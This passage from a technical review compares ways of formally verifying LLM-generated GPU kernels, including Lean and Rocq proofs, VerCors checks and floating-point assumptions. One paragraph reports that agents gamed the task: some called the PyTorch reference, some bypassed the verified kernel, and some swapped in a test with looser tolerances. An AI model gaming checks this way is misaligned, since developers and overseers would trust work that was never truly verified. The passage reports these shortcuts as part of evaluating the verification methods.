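A fault found this way may matter only for some ways of launching the kernel. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a sigmoid kernel by GPT-4.1 that processes four elements per thread and, they argue, lets several blocks write the leftover elements. In the printed code, each block starts at an offset equal to its index times the block size. At most three elements are left over, so a second block can reach them only if blocks have one or two threads, and there is no race at an ordinary block size such as 256.

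To show equivalence, the model writes the kernel's formula in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proves it equal to the reference. VerCors must then verify that the CUDA code computes that formula. The model also writes the translation for this last step, which people currently check by hand.

Chatterjee and colleagues argue that a mistaken annotation does no harm because the proof will fail. That is true if the annotation makes a false claim about the kernel, but an annotation can also restrict when the claim applies. If it allows only blocks of 256 threads, the proof covers no other size. If its conditions are impossible to meet, the proof can succeed without covering any calls. The researchers ran basic checks for such conditions.

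### Writing the kernel in a language with proofs

Martínez and Sorensen had agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language for verified GPU code, instead of adding proofs to CUDA code afterwards. The agents wrote a kernel, translated it to CUDA and tested it. They then wrote a specification of the correct output and a proof, and used the verifier's error messages to revise the proof or the kernel. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 produced verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks.

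The agents relied heavily on people, who planned much of the shared library, reviewed each solution and intervened when an agent got stuck. Once the library had the right building blocks, a new kernel took about 60 to 150 lines. The library still lacks a few proofs about which parts of the program can access which memory, and the verifier assumes those claims are true. The kernels are also slower than hand-tuned CUDA, so they don't yet provide the speed developers usually want from a rewrite.

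Requiring a proof didn't stop the agents from taking shortcuts. Some submitted Python code that called the PyTorch reference, some wrote ordinary CUDA that bypassed the verified kernel, and some replaced KernelBench's test with one that had looser tolerances. Martínez and Sorensen explicitly banned these tricks and had a person check every solution. They also scanned the code for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof.

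For simple operations such as ReLU, the specification requires the exact floating-point result. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 such tasks, although their table lists 22. For the other tasks, the specification requires only that the kernel would be correct if its arithmetic were exact, and sets no limit on rounding error.

### Treating floats as real numbers

Racer, Dirigo and Volta make the same assumption for every kernel, and the formulas in ProofWright use integers or real numbers. This removes false alarms about rounding. A matrix multiplication that adds from left to right is correct under this assumption, even though KernelBench rejects it. But some formulas that are equal for real numbers behave very differently on a GPU:

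| Two equal formulas | Input | Result of the first | Result of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax with and without subtracting the maximum, fp32 | (100, 0) | about (1, 0) | (NaN, 0) |
| max(x, 0) and (x + \|x\|)/2, fp32 | 2 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³⁸ | ∞ |
| variance as mean((x − μ)²) and as mean(x²) − μ², fp32 | (10,000, 10,001) | 0.25 | 0, or −0.25 with a fused multiply-add |

The first two pairs come from the papers. In its main example, Volta proves that a softmax without the subtraction is equivalent to the version in FlashAttention, and ProofWright proves that the two forms of ReLU are equal over the integers. Both proofs are correct, but a developer who swapped one program for the other could get infinities or NaNs.

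A real-number proof also misses lost precision, for the same reason. Volta treats a conversion from fp32 to fp16 as no change, so it would accept a kernel that silently does its arithmetic in fp16. Developers who use such a proof therefore still need numerical tests, especially with large values and long sums. These tests can use a fairly generous tolerance, because the proof has already ruled out a wrong formula.

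Dirigo's default settings go further and treat some approximations as exact. For example, they equate GELU with a common tanh approximation. At x = 2.5, the two differ by 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than KernelBench's current fp32 tolerance allows. Users can turn this setting off.

### Proof with exact floating-point arithmetic

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) keeps fp32 rounding in the proof. A fixed program, not a language model, translates both the PyTorch reference and the CUDA kernel into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. An automatic solver tries to prove the two translations equal, and if it fails, an agent can continue the proof. A separate tool, VerCors, checks for races and invalid memory accesses.

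Lean has no exact model of CUDA's exponential, so the translation represents it by a symbol with no known properties. This is enough to prove that a sigmoid kernel matches its PyTorch reference, since both compute 1/(1 + exp(−x)) with the same symbol and the same rounding steps. The proof holds whatever values exp returns, provided that PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential function.

On a task with the activation function ELU, GPT-5.6 Terra used CUDA's fast approximate exponential. The translation gave the fast and standard exponentials different symbols, so the solver couldn't match them, and the model went back to the standard one in the next round. The failed proof meant that the functions weren't known to be identical, but it didn't measure how much their results differed. The faster kernel might have been acceptable if the developer had agreed to a small error.

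Browne and colleagues gave two models 30 KernelBench problems and up to five valid attempts at each:

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equal to the reference in Lean | 18 | 30 |
| Proved safe in VerCors | 23 | 23 |
| Both | 11 | 22 |
| Total running time | about 14 hours | about 9 hours |

That is an average of 28 minutes per problem for GPT-5.6 Terra and 18 for Claude Opus 5, far more than ProofWright's three minutes. The researchers selected problems that their translator could handle and ran each model only once, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the models would perform on KernelBench as a whole.

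A failed proof doesn't always mean a faulty kernel. Claude Opus 5's first version of one matrix multiplication was already safe, but VerCors couldn't prove that it was until the model repeated the array sizes inside the loops. In another task, the model wrote ReLU as "if y < 0 then 0, else y". This returns −0 for an input of −0, while the reference returns +0, a difference that allclose doesn't detect. The model changed the condition to y ≤ 0, which matches the reference on every input, but the solver still couldn't prove that the two were equivalent.

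GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax failed all five times because it used fmaxf to find the maximum. Browne and colleagues call this a genuine mismatch because fmaxf ignores NaNs. But if a row contains a NaN, a softmax that uses fmaxf still returns NaN for the whole row, so the final results probably agree. If so, the system rejected a correct kernel because an intermediate value differed.

The greatest restriction is on the order of additions, which is part of the specification for matrix multiplication. A kernel that splits a long sum among threads would therefore fail even if it were more accurate. This rules out many rewrites that make kernels fast, though Browne and colleagues did not aim for speed. PyTorch's GPU library also splits long sums, so a kernel proved equal to the Lean version of the reference may still return different bits from PyTorch.

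The Lean proof also applies to a sequential version of the kernel, which the translator produces by assuming there are no races. The result therefore depends on the translator being correct and on VerCors confirming that there are no races.

### Shapes and specifications

Racer, Dirigo and Volta prove equivalence only for the shapes they run. A proof for rows of 1,024 elements can't reveal a mistake in the code for a partly filled last block, so developers have to choose awkward sizes, as they do in testing. Racer can prove a kernel equivalent in one configuration and show that it isn't equivalent in another. The restriction to specific shapes isn't a drawback for a kernel that will only run at one shape. Kuiper can cover all sizes at once, because its specifications can treat matrix dimensions as variables.

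A proof of equivalence also shows that a kernel is correct only if the reference is correct. Vu and Tan compared some kernels with simple references drafted by a language model, and others with the same kernel in a different configuration. If both versions contain the same wrong formula, Racer reports them as equivalent. When Racer finds a difference, a person still has to decide which program is wrong.

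A written specification can also be too weak. If a softmax specification requires only that the outputs are non-negative and each row sums to 1, a kernel that ignores its input and fills rows of length N with 1/N would satisfy it. Martínez and Sorensen reduce this risk by reusing specifications and having people read them, which is easier than reading the kernels because the specifications are much shorter. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote Rocq definitions for nearly a hundred PyTorch operations and checked them against PyTorch with more than 200 test cases, so even their proofs depend partly on ordinary testing.
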